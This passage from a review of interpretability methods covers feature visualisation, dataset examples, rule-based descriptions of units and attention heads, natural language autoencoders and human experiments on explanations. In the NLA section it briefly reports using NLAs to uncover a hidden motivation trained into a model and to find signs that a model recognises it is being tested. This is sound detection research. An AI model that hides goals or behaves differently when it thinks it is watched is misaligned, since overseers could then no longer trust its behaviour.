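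Plain maximisation also remains in use. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply one framework to convolutional networks and vision transformers, including their intermediate layers. They use the same procedure to generate adversarial examples, so explanatory and adversarial images differ mainly in the constraints placed on them. Görgün and colleagues see diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, as a promising route to photorealism, but warn that these models could introduce their own artefacts, an objection also raised against earlier generators.

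### Choosing real examples

Finding dataset examples is simpler than synthesising images, but it still involves several choices. Erhan and colleagues complained in 2009 that nobody knew how many examples to keep or how to combine them, and that it was hard to see which part of an image caused the response.

Cropping helps with the last problem. *DUNE* (2026) ranks pairs of an image and a position rather than whole images, so one photograph can appear several times for different reasons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that SAE features in early layers often activate on only a few patches, sometimes just one. This makes the full image useless as an explanation, so the paper displays the patches instead.

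Counterexamples help identify what the examples have in common. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) pairs the images that activate a unit most strongly with similar ones that barely activate it. A vision-language model produced more specific descriptions from both sets than from the strongest images alone. This matters most for subtle features. If every image in a medical dataset shows a skin lesion, "skin lesion" describes all the top examples but doesn't explain why they activate the unit more than other images do.

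The top-ranked examples are also a small and unusual part of the data. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) labelled units at different levels of activation and found that the mix of labels changed with the level. For instance, widening the range at the top brought in more colour labels and fewer scene labels. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), examples from the middle of the activation range revealed a bias that the model was known to have learned, but the strongest examples did not. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that, within a single neuron of a Llama language model, different concepts produced bell-shaped distributions of activations with limited overlap. If that is common, what a neuron responds to varies with the strength of its response.

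### Condensing many photographs into parts

*Understanding Deep Architectures by Visual Summaries* (Godi, Carletti and colleagues, 2018) condenses the photographs of a class into a few recurring parts instead of just listing examples. Its aim is close to that of the 2003 epitome, but the parts are those that matter to a classifier.

For each photograph, a program searches for a small area that, when blurred, eliminates the network's confidence in the class. Penalties keep the area compact and make every pixel either fully inside or fully outside it. The program then compares parts of these areas across photographs and groups the ones that match, using a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of groups. Each group, called a "visual summary", contains about 32 images on average.

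Godi and colleagues asked 50 people to name the parts. For "robin" the most common names were head, body, legs, wings and tail. For "cowboy hat" they were ear, face and chin; hat was not among them. The names for "miniskirt" included face and head. The blurred areas therefore included the wearer, and the network seems to have used the wearer as well as the clothing. They measured the effect of blurring the whole area, so we don't know whether the face matters by itself.

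They also counted the summaries for four networks over 18 classes. The average rose from 5 for AlexNet (57.1% accuracy) to 6.33 for ResNet50 (76.2%), and they conclude that better networks recognise more parts. Four networks are weak evidence for that, and the count depends on the matching algorithm, which sometimes failed when cars faced in opposite directions. The paper's more useful idea is that summaries can be used to make predictions. If AlexNet relies on a golden retriever's nose, eyes and mouth, it should probably fail on a photograph that lacks them.

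### Causes and companions

The main argument for optimised images is that they separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. If every photograph of a beak also contains grass, dataset examples can't show which of the two the unit detects. An optimised image can, because the optimisation follows the gradient and changes only pixels that affect the activation. If grass has no influence on the unit, it should not appear in the image.

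This argument weakens as the pictures become more natural. *Feature Visualization* arranges the methods on a spectrum from unconstrained search to dataset examples, with the risk of misleading correlations increasing towards the latter. A generator trained on photographs of birds may reintroduce the grass, and *VITAL* needs an extra step to keep it out.

Real examples have the advantage of being the kind of input the network normally receives, and they cover weak responses as well as strong ones. An optimised image usually produces a much higher activation than any photograph, and a unit may behave differently at that level. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that networks process optimised and natural images largely along different paths.

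The two methods work best as a check on each other. Olah and his co-authors describe a unit whose optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, as if it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several different images for the unit, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to fur. Examples from the dataset broadly confirmed this. One was a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur, which the first interpretation would not have predicted.

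### Units with several triggers

A single picture is most misleading when a unit responds to unrelated things. Consider a unit that computes

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 0.9 max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The unit responds to an edge in either direction, slightly less when black comes first. With pixels limited to the range from 0 to 1, a search that starts at (0.6, 0.5) ends at (1, 0), where the response is 1. A search that starts at (0.5, 0.6) ends at (0, 1), where the response is 0.9. Erhan and colleagues kept the best result from nine starts, which here would almost always be (1, 0). That image would correctly show the input with the strongest response, but someone who relied on it would wrongly predict no response to (0, 1).

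*Feature Visualization* deals with this by optimising several images at once and rewarding differences between them. For one unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. For another unit, they showed various kinds of ball. But rewarding differences has side effects too, and sometimes made unrelated details such as eyes appear.

Researchers can sort the real examples that activate a unit most strongly into groups. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) describes a channel whose strongest patches fell into two visually distinct clusters, with about 54% in one and 44% in the other. A neighbouring channel responded only to dog faces. Most of the units that split had two or three clusters. *NeuronScope* (2026) found separate clusters of text for a neuron in a Llama model. One of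 the neuron's triggers was field names in requests to web services.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples texts from several high levels of activation, groups them into a fixed number of clusters and has a language model describe each cluster. Its clustering method, k-means, always returns the number of clusters requested, even for a unit with a single trigger. Any clustering also depends on how the model that compares the examples represents similarity, which may not match the similarities that affect the unit's activation.

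Clusters alone therefore do not establish that a unit has two meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls a neuron "polysemantic" only if inputs with either concept activate it strongly and changing those activations alters the model's behaviour for both. Neither photographs nor optimised images can show that the second condition is met.

### When the dataset determines the meaning

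A unit can also appear to have one clear meaning because the dataset contains only one of its triggers. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found this in the language model BERT (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*). They collected the sentences that activated a neuron most in each of several datasets. Within one dataset, these sentences often seemed to share a single simple concept, but in another dataset the same neuron seemed to encode something else. The same happened with combinations of neurons, so choosing a different direction in the activations does not avoid the problem.

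Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar content have activations that lie close together, so the top sentences along almost any direction tend to resemble one another, and a person who reads them will find a theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) states their result more strongly, calling the concepts from different datasets entirely unrelated.

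Later work on images has made part of the problem precise. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider methods that score every concept on a list by how well it matches a neuron's activations, then choose the best. They prove limits on how far a score from n random images can be from its true value. If the score is accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error for all |C| concepts is at most

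√( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.023, or about two percentage points. Another common score, AUROC, is the chance that an image with the concept activates the neuron more than an image without it. Its limit also depends on how often the concept occurs. For a concept present in one image in a thousand, or about ten images in this dataset, the limit is 0.73, which is practically useless for a score between 0 and 1.

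A score that can be estimated accurately may still be a poor measure of how well a concept describes a neuron. In one of their simulations, a neuron is active on 5% of images and a rare concept is present in 0.1%. The two agree on 95.1% of images, mostly because the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. But the concept is almost worthless as a description of the neuron, because it is present in only 1.8% of the images that activate it.

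Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a neuron's label is by labelling the neuron again on each of 100 datasets drawn at random, with replacement, from the original. In a ResNet-50, a method that compares activations with hand-marked areas of images gave more stable and concrete labels than a method based on CLIP, which sometimes proposed words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

Neither the limits nor the stability test protects against the illusion in BERT. The limits hold for new images from the same source as the originals, and resampling a collection cannot add a trigger that the collection lacks. A neuron could receive the same label in all 100 trials and still respond to something else in the next dataset. *DUNE* notes that whoever chooses the dataset also defines the concepts the method can find.

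## Describing features by rules

A photograph that activates a unit leaves the reader to guess which of its properties matters, and so does an optimised image. A rule description turns the guess into an explicit condition on the input, such as "the text contains 'If' and later 'then'". It predicts that a feature is active on every input that meets the condition and inactive on all others, so anyone can apply it to a new input and compare the prediction with what the network does. (Fan's fuzzy comparison gives only a degree of match.)

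### Scoring a rule as a prediction

Suppose that a feature is active in 50 of 100 new texts, and that a rule makes these predictions:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Rule predicts "active" | 40 | 5 |
| Rule predicts "inactive" | 10 | 45 |

Precision is the share of "active" predictions that are correct, here 40/45 = 0.89. Recall is the share of active texts that the rule finds, here 40/50 = 0.80. Either number can be high for a useless rule. "Always active" has a recall of 1, and a rule that covers a single safe case can have a precision of 1. The F1 score combines them so that a low value of either pulls it down:

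F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.84

F1 does not count the 45 texts that the rule correctly leaves out. A rule for a rare feature therefore can't score well just by predicting "inactive" nearly everywhere, as it could with plain accuracy in the simulation by Yan and colleagues.

A person or a language model can also use a description in ordinary words to predict a feature's activity on new text. EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations* sets out a demanding test of such predictions for SAE features. A language model reads the descriptions and predicts how strongly each feature is active. The predicted values then replace the real ones inside the network, which should behave almost as before if the descriptions are good. Even with perfect descriptions, the network's behavior would change somewhat, because the SAE does not reproduce the network's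 activations exactly.

### Logical formulas for image units

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described units in an image network by formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They built on NetDissect, an earlier method that gives each unit the single best label from a fixed list. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes. Their labels came from a collection of images annotated pixel by pixel with 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours.

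For each unit, a program enlarges the feature map to the size of the image and marks the pixels where the activation is in the top 0.5%. It scores a formula by the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked area and the area the formula picks out, which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one. (For the table above, the same calculation gives 40/55 = 0.73. IoU and F1 always rank rules in the same order, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).) There are too many formulas to try them all, so the program uses a beam search. It extends the ten best formulas found so far with further concepts using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best results and repeats.

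Longer formulas fitted better, with the mean IoU rising from 0.059 for one concept to 0.099 for up to ten, and little beyond that. NetDissect labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places but excludes football fields, and its IoU is 0.17. This is a much better description, since it predicts a response to tennis courts that "bullring" does not. But an IoU of 0.17 corresponds to an F1 of only 0.29, and the mean IoU of 0.099 corresponds to about 0.18.

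The 0.5% cut-off explains part of these low scores. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, its IoU with a region covering 0.5% of them can't exceed 0.1, even if the unit's strongest responses all fall on that concept. The cut-off also means the formulas describe only strong responses. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, therefore consider such explanations incomplete and look for formulas for several ranges of activation instead.

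Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the rest responded to at least some unrelated things. Among the meaningful units, 28 had formulas whose words seem unrelated, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Using that formula as a clue and looking at the pictures, Mu and Andreas concluded that the unit detects vertical rails, a concept that the annotations lack. If they are right, someone who takes the formula literally will wrongly expect no response to a barred window.

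Later work has loosened several of these restrictions. According to *CoSy* (2024), the method needs images with marked areas and mainly suits convolutional units. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model instead of people to mark the areas, and lets users add or remove concepts. Users could then add vertical rails to the list, but only if they thought of them. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses the problem that a beam search may miss the best formula. Checking every formula in the setting of Mu and Andreas would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

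A formula can describe a neuron well even when the network reasons poorly. Mu and Andreas also studied a language network that classifies a sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. In this network, features that fit a short rule are often shortcuts. One neuron, for example, was active when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, a crude sign of contradiction. The better a formula described a neuron, the less accurate the network was on inputs that activated it (a correlation of −0.60). For the image units, the correlation was positive, at 0.31.

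### Rewriting an attention head

Mu and Andreas found their formulas by comparing activations with labels, without looking at how the network computes those activations. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, instead derive rules from the parameters of an attention head. Each attention layer of a language model has several heads that work in parallel. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the head averages information from that token and the earlier ones, using weights, called attention, that add up to 1.

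Earlier work on how SAE features interact took the attention in a given text as fixed. It could trace which tokens mattered there but not why the head chose them. Friedman and colleagues express both steps in terms of features. Let fₖ(xᵢ) be the strength of input feature k at token i, and let t be the current token. An output feature of the head then has the activation

σ( Σᵢ aᵢ Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) · value(k) )

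where σ is the ReLU and the attention aᵢ is proportional to

exp( Σ f_q(xₜ) fₖ(xᵢ) · attn(q, k) )

with the sum running over all pairs of features q and k. The number value(k) measures how much feature k raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to it. The number attn(q, k) measures how strongly feature q at the current token (the query) draws attention to feature k at another token (the key). Both come from multiplying the head's weight matrices by the directions of the SAE features, so neither requires running the model. As in a bilinear layer, the attention score depends on products of two inputs. The formulas are exact except for the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce.

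These two numbers give three kinds of rule. In a skip-gram rule, both are positive, and a token with feature k followed later by one with feature q activates the output feature. For example, one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has "If" as its strongest key and "then" as the matching query, with a value score of 0.139 and an attention score of 0.132. It responds to "then" in sentences such as "If you want to take the risk, then".

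An absence rule arises when another key draws more attention than k but has a negative value score. Another first-layer feature responds to "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so "twitter" lowers the sum mainly by taking attention away from "://". If both input features have strength 1 and all the attention is on "://", the sum is 0.119. If "twitter" takes three quarters of the attention, the sum falls to 0.25 × 0.119 − 0.75 × 0.007 = 0.025, about a fifth as much.

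Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier constructions in which a head counts by dividing its attention between a word and the token that marks the beginning of the text. If these tokens have equal weight, one occurrence of the word receives 1/2 of the attention, two receive 2/3 and three receive 3/4. A feature with a threshold of 0.6 would therefore switch on at the second occurrence. In GPT-2 small, one first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. The output of a counting rule can also depend on whether promoting or suppressing tokens are more frequent.

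### How well the rules predict

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small and sampled 100 features per head. They took the input features from an existing SAE with a dictionary of 24,576, which allows about 604 million query-key pairs for each output feature. To shorten the list, they kept the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores.

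They then ranked these 10,000 pairs in two ways. The weight-based method multiplies each pair's attention score by its value score. The gradient-based method runs the model on a small set of texts and measures how much the output feature would change if a pair's influence changed slightly. A list of the top pairs predicts that the output feature is active if the text contains any of them.

The gradient-based lists found more of the active examples with fewer pairs, but they also produced more false positives. The scoring may exaggerate the difference in false positives, because a list that never predicts "active" receives a precision of 1. Both methods improved with longer lists. Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well, though they set no cut-off for "well". Features in higher layers had lower F1 scores and needed more rules, which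 they suggest may be partly due to the SAE features.

### What the strongest examples hide

The informative texts for discovering the "twitter" exception are near misses, which meet the main condition but fail to activate the feature. The texts that activate the feature most are full of web addresses and lack the word "twitter", but they also lack thousands of other words that have no effect, so reading them would not reveal the exception. Random texts where the feature is inactive do not help much either, because few of them contain a web address. The weights help locate near misses because they show which keys compete for attention.

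To test whether these competitors have an effect, Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of the suppressing word to the start of texts that activate first-layer features. The average activation fell further with each copy. In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its suppressor, and those examples had lower activations on average.

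The paper gives three figures for how common absence rules are: over a quarter of first-layer features in the abstract, over a third of skip-gram features in the introduction, and "the majority" of features in the main text. A chart in the appendix shows the share rising in higher layers, so "the majority" probably refers to all layers together. The first two figures may differ because one covers all features and the other only those with a skip-gram rule, but Friedman and colleagues do not explain the difference.

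All these figures use a lenient criterion. A feature counts as having an absence rule if any one of the 24,576 possible keys draws more attention than the feature's main key and has a value score even slightly below zero. The figures therefore show how many features have a potential suppressor. They don't measure how often that suppressor changes a prediction, and the experiment with added words covers only the first layer.

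### Long lists and flattering scores

Some lists of 100 rules are easy to understand. Another first-layer feature responds to text about cars, and its list pairs words such as "vehicle" and "truck" with words such as "cruise" and "seat". A reader can summarize this list as "cars", but that summary is the kind of guess the rules were meant to replace.

In higher layers, the conditions refer to features from the layers below rather than to words, and those features need descriptions of their own. Replacing each feature with its own rules makes the list longer at every layer, and the rules ignore the other layers that sit between attention layers. The method also treats each pair of features separately, whereas attention depends on the sum of all the pairs' contributions. For example, "then" might attend to "If" only when the two words are close together.

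The test set makes the rules look more accurate than they would be in ordinary text. It contained equal numbers of active and inactive examples, about 50 of each, so the rule "always active" would already have an F1 of 0.67. The rule in the opening table raised a false alarm on 5 of 50 inactive texts, or 10%. If the feature were active in only 1% of ordinary texts, then among 10,000 texts the rule would find 80 of the 100 active ones but also raise 990 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 0.89 to 0.07 and its F1 from 0.84 to 0.14. Even with one false alarm per 50 inactive texts, precision would be only 0.29. A 1% rate is realistic, since a feature could qualify for the experiment if it was active in well under 1% of the 50,000 sequences.

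The active examples were those with the strongest activations, so the scores give little information about weaker ones. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation favours recall over precision, because a random sample rarely includes near misses.

The features themselves come from data. SAEs trained on different text, or with different settings, could divide the same activations into different features, and the rules would change with them. Friedman and colleagues propose learning the features in a way that favours short rules. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, instead use the model's own neurons, which they note need no additional training or labels. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They chose these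 neurons partly by reading the passages that activated them most, so this approach also depends on data.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata blames GoogLeNet's architecture, and weak tools for studying it, for units that seem to respond to both cats and cars. Cammarata disputes the usual explanation, which is that networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this explanation a working hypothesis. If it holds widely, researchers could write rules for neurons directly, but the rules could still be long.

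### Describing internal activity in words

Rewriting a whole model as rules would be a very large project. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the comparable goal of explaining models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now focuses more on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading their output.

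Several recent tools translate a model's activations into words. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how small changes in the activations at one layer affect the output, averages these measurements over many texts and uses the average to list words that the activations represent. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) call an improved version the J++ lens. It first groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor results.

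A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes whole paragraphs instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built it from two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both are first trained on another model's summaries of the preceding text, after which the reconstructions account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Further training, which rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, raises this to 60–80%.

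Unlike a rule, an NLA description concerns one activation in one text and gives no condition for when the same activation would occur elsewhere, so one cannot calculate its precision or recall. The reconstruction score measures how much information the second copy can extract from the words, not whether they are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* demonstrates this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. An NLA first trained on implausible statements reconstructed activations nearly as well as the others, although 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible.

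Copying can also raise the score. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one variant copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, against 2.8 for the standard version. Its reconstructions accounted for about 80% of the variation. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached 64%. The paper does not treat this as a major problem at present, because the variant did no worse overall on other tests of its descriptions.

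Some false statements are easy to catch. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a model the first line of a rhyme about a carrot, the NLA correctly indicated that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit", but it also quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends looking for recurring themes rather than trusting single statements, and checking them by other means. Used this way, NLAs can help find a hidden motivation that researchers have trained into a model. In one test, automated investigators succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% with other tools.

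Statements about what a model "believes" are harder to check. On a standard set of programming problems, NLA descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test in 26% of cases, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic also made such descriptions less frequent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that these comparisons do not establish a belief, because an internal state that represented only the artificial style of a prompt, or the format of a benchmark, would produce the same differences.

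## Experiments with people: do the pictures help them predict?

Testing pictures requires experiments with people. A program can check a rule against new text, but a picture has no condition to check, so someone has to look at it and form an expectation. Most of these experiments use a forced choice, in which participants see reference images for one unit, then two new images, and pick the one they think activates the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

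People sometimes beat 50% without any reference images, so accuracy alone can flatter a picture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore measures the usefulness of an explanation as a difference:

P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it)

### Photographs against optimised images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe was the first such test on units inside a network rather than on its final decisions. They used GoogLeNet and made optimised images with the method from *Feature Visualization* (2017). One side of the screen showed nine reference images that activate a channel strongly, and the other showed nine that activate it weakly. Between them were two ImageNet photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The reference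 images were optimised in one condition, photographs in another, and absent in a third.

Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline. To their surprise, photographs helped participants more than optimised images did. The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs (± 2, two standard errors), 82% with optimised images (± 4) and close to 50% without references. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. Photographs were more helpful in most layers, and even for channels that researchers had selected because their optimised images looked clear.

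A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images:

| References | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strong and nine weak | 72% | 91% |

The lower row comes from an experiment with the same set-up as the first. Accuracy with photographs hardly changed, but accuracy with optimised images was ten points lower, so the size of the gap between the two is uncertain. Participants who knew convolutional networks well did no better than those who did not. Participants' opinions of the optimised images varied widely, and a few found them exhausting to interpret.

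Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good reason to test on photographs, but it means the result can't be extended to unusual inputs such as adversarial examples. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks process optimised images along different paths from natural ones, which they suggest is another possible reason for the gap.

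Photographs may also help participants predict correctly without helping them understand the unit much better. If a unit detects beaks and all its reference photographs also contain grass, a participant can pick the test photograph with grass and be right.

### Hiding part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which such companions should help less. They took a photograph that activates a unit strongly and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square hidden. They placed the square to leave the unit's activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activates the unit more. If optimised images isolate what causes a unit to respond, they should help participants do this task well.

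Each of five groups of 50 people saw a different kind of reference, or none. People were right in 67% of trials (± 4) with optimised images and 60% (± 3) with no references, so by the formula above, the usefulness of the optimised images was about 7 percentage points. Photographs did just as well, and so did a mixture of photographs and optimised images. The fifth group saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that mattered most to the unit, and even this strong hint did not raise accuracy above 67%.

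People can score above 50% without references because they have sensible expectations about photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues tested simple strategies that use no knowledge of the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible was correct 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area, such as blue sky. People with reference images did only about four points better than these strategies.

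Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. Some units were much easier than others, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. Some of the difficulty comes from the test rather than from the pictures, because a square of fixed size can cover only half of the relevant feature or also cover its surroundings.

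Photographs no longer had the lead they had in the first task. Part of that lead may have come from accompanying details such as grass, which appear in both copies of the test photograph here. But all the scores were also lower in this task, which left less room for a difference, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Newer kinds of optimised image

All these optimised images came from the 2017 recipe. Fel and colleagues used the occlusion task to test their own method, MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave in the image. The 191 people they recruited saw MACO images with or without a mask, images from the older recipe, or no images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) analyses the data of 174 participants and reports that accuracy depended on both the kind of image and the network.

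The units in this study came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a class. That makes guessing easier, because the photograph usually shows an object of that class. In a pilot study with 42 people, participants who saw no optimised images still chose correctly in 83% of trials.

In 2025, Görgün and colleagues used the same type of questionnaire to compare their method, VITAL, with other visualisation methods. These studies concern which synthetic images are more useful, and they do not overturn the earlier ranking, since Fel and colleagues had no group that saw only photographs. It would be interesting to compare VITAL's images with photographs, because the method copies the statistics of real images and could also pick up whatever tends to appear alongside a feature in them.

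### Larger networks and harder questions

By 2023, image classifiers had become much larger and more accurate than GoogLeNet. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether the classifiers' units had also become easier to understand. They repeated the first task with nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. They drew 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit.

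Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time on every network when the references were photographs. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, although the networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. With optimised images, participants tended to do worse on the more accurate networks.

Photographs helped participants more than optimised images did on every network that the researchers tested with both. They did not test optimised images for vision transformers, for which they found no generally accepted method. For the other networks, they adjusted the method for each unit so that its optimised images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Weak activation therefore cannot explain the poor results. One network was trained to resist adversarial examples, which should make its optimised images less noisy. These images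 helped participants more than those of the ordinary version, but photographs still helped far more.

All the results so far come from an easy version of the task, with test images from the two extremes of a unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used less extreme test images, starting with the 99th percentile of activation, and kept the same reference images. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and fell almost to 50% when they were optimised images. The units that had been easiest to interpret did not always remain so.

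Extreme test images make the task easier because participants can tell them apart with only a vague idea of what the unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to dog fur, but a participant thinks it responds to "animals". If the image that activates the unit most is a close-up of a terrier and the one that activates it least is a lorry, the participant will choose correctly, but the same idea would not help them choose between a terrier and a frog.

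A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Assume that a unit's activations follow a bell curve, and that a participant estimates the activation of each image with a random error of fixed size. In a set of 50,000 images, the most extreme ones lie about four standard deviations from the average. Set the error so that the participant is right 92% of the time on those. The same participant then has the following accuracy on other pairs:

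| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most extreme of 50,000 | 92% |
| 99th and 1st percentiles | 79% |
| 95th and 5th percentiles | 72% |
| Two images picked at random | 58% |

The participant understands the unit equally well in all four rows. Real participants may not follow this model, but it shows that someone could score 92% on extreme images and still predict little better than guessing on ordinary ones.

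The harder version may be unfair to participants. If moderately strong images activate a unit for a different reason than the strongest ones, the references contain no information about them. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distributions of activations and found only one, which tapered off smoothly. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because responses to several overlapping concepts can also add up to one smooth peak. If the objection is correct, it also counts against the references as summaries of the unit, since a person who relies on them will still make wrong predictions.

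### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Participants can also choose the right image by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, give the example of a unit whose weakly activating reference images show corn. If one of the two test images also shows corn, the participant can infer that the other is the answer without knowing what the unit detects.

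To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Accuracy should then have been 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 had seemed slightly more interpretable than the transformer, with 83% accuracy against 80%. However, the ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer's is about 27 points above, which reverses their order.

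Elimination probably does not explain why people predict better with photographs than with optimised images. Borowski and colleagues also tested references with no weakly activating images, which makes elimination impossible, and participants still did better with photographs.

A high score therefore shows that a set of pictures is useful for a particular task, but not that they are faithful. The participant who follows the grass gets the right answer from a wrong idea of the unit. Conversely, people might do badly with a deep epitome even when it is exact.

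The scores also do not show how useful the pictures are to a researcher at work. The experts in these experiments had the same reference images as everyone else and could only choose. A researcher can edit an image, run the network again, inspect the weights and drop a hypothesis that fails. Olah and his co-authors identified their fur detector by this kind of checking. The group that saw mixed references in 2021 had both kinds of image but could not follow up on what they noticed.

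### Naming a feature and pointing to it

Another approach is to ask people what a unit detects. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) did this with optimised images for units in AlexNet, as one of several measures of how selective a unit is for a kind of object. The paper notes that such measures disagree, which has led researchers to different conclusions about when networks learn selective representations of objects. Naming what a unit detects is also weaker evidence than predicting how it will respond. People may all see a lighthouse in a unit's picture, but the unit could still ignore most lighthouses or respond to chimneys.

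Ratings are even weaker evidence, because they measure only whether a picture seems to make sense. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, 16 students looked at pictures of SAE features and neurons and judged whether each was interpretable, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no".

Colin and colleagues compared people's confidence with their performance, using SAE features from six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps of where it is active in them. One group then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Clicks were scored on a scale where 50 meant a place with average activity and 100 the most active place. Another group described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A language model measured how similar the descriptions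 of each feature were.

| Network | Pointing | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

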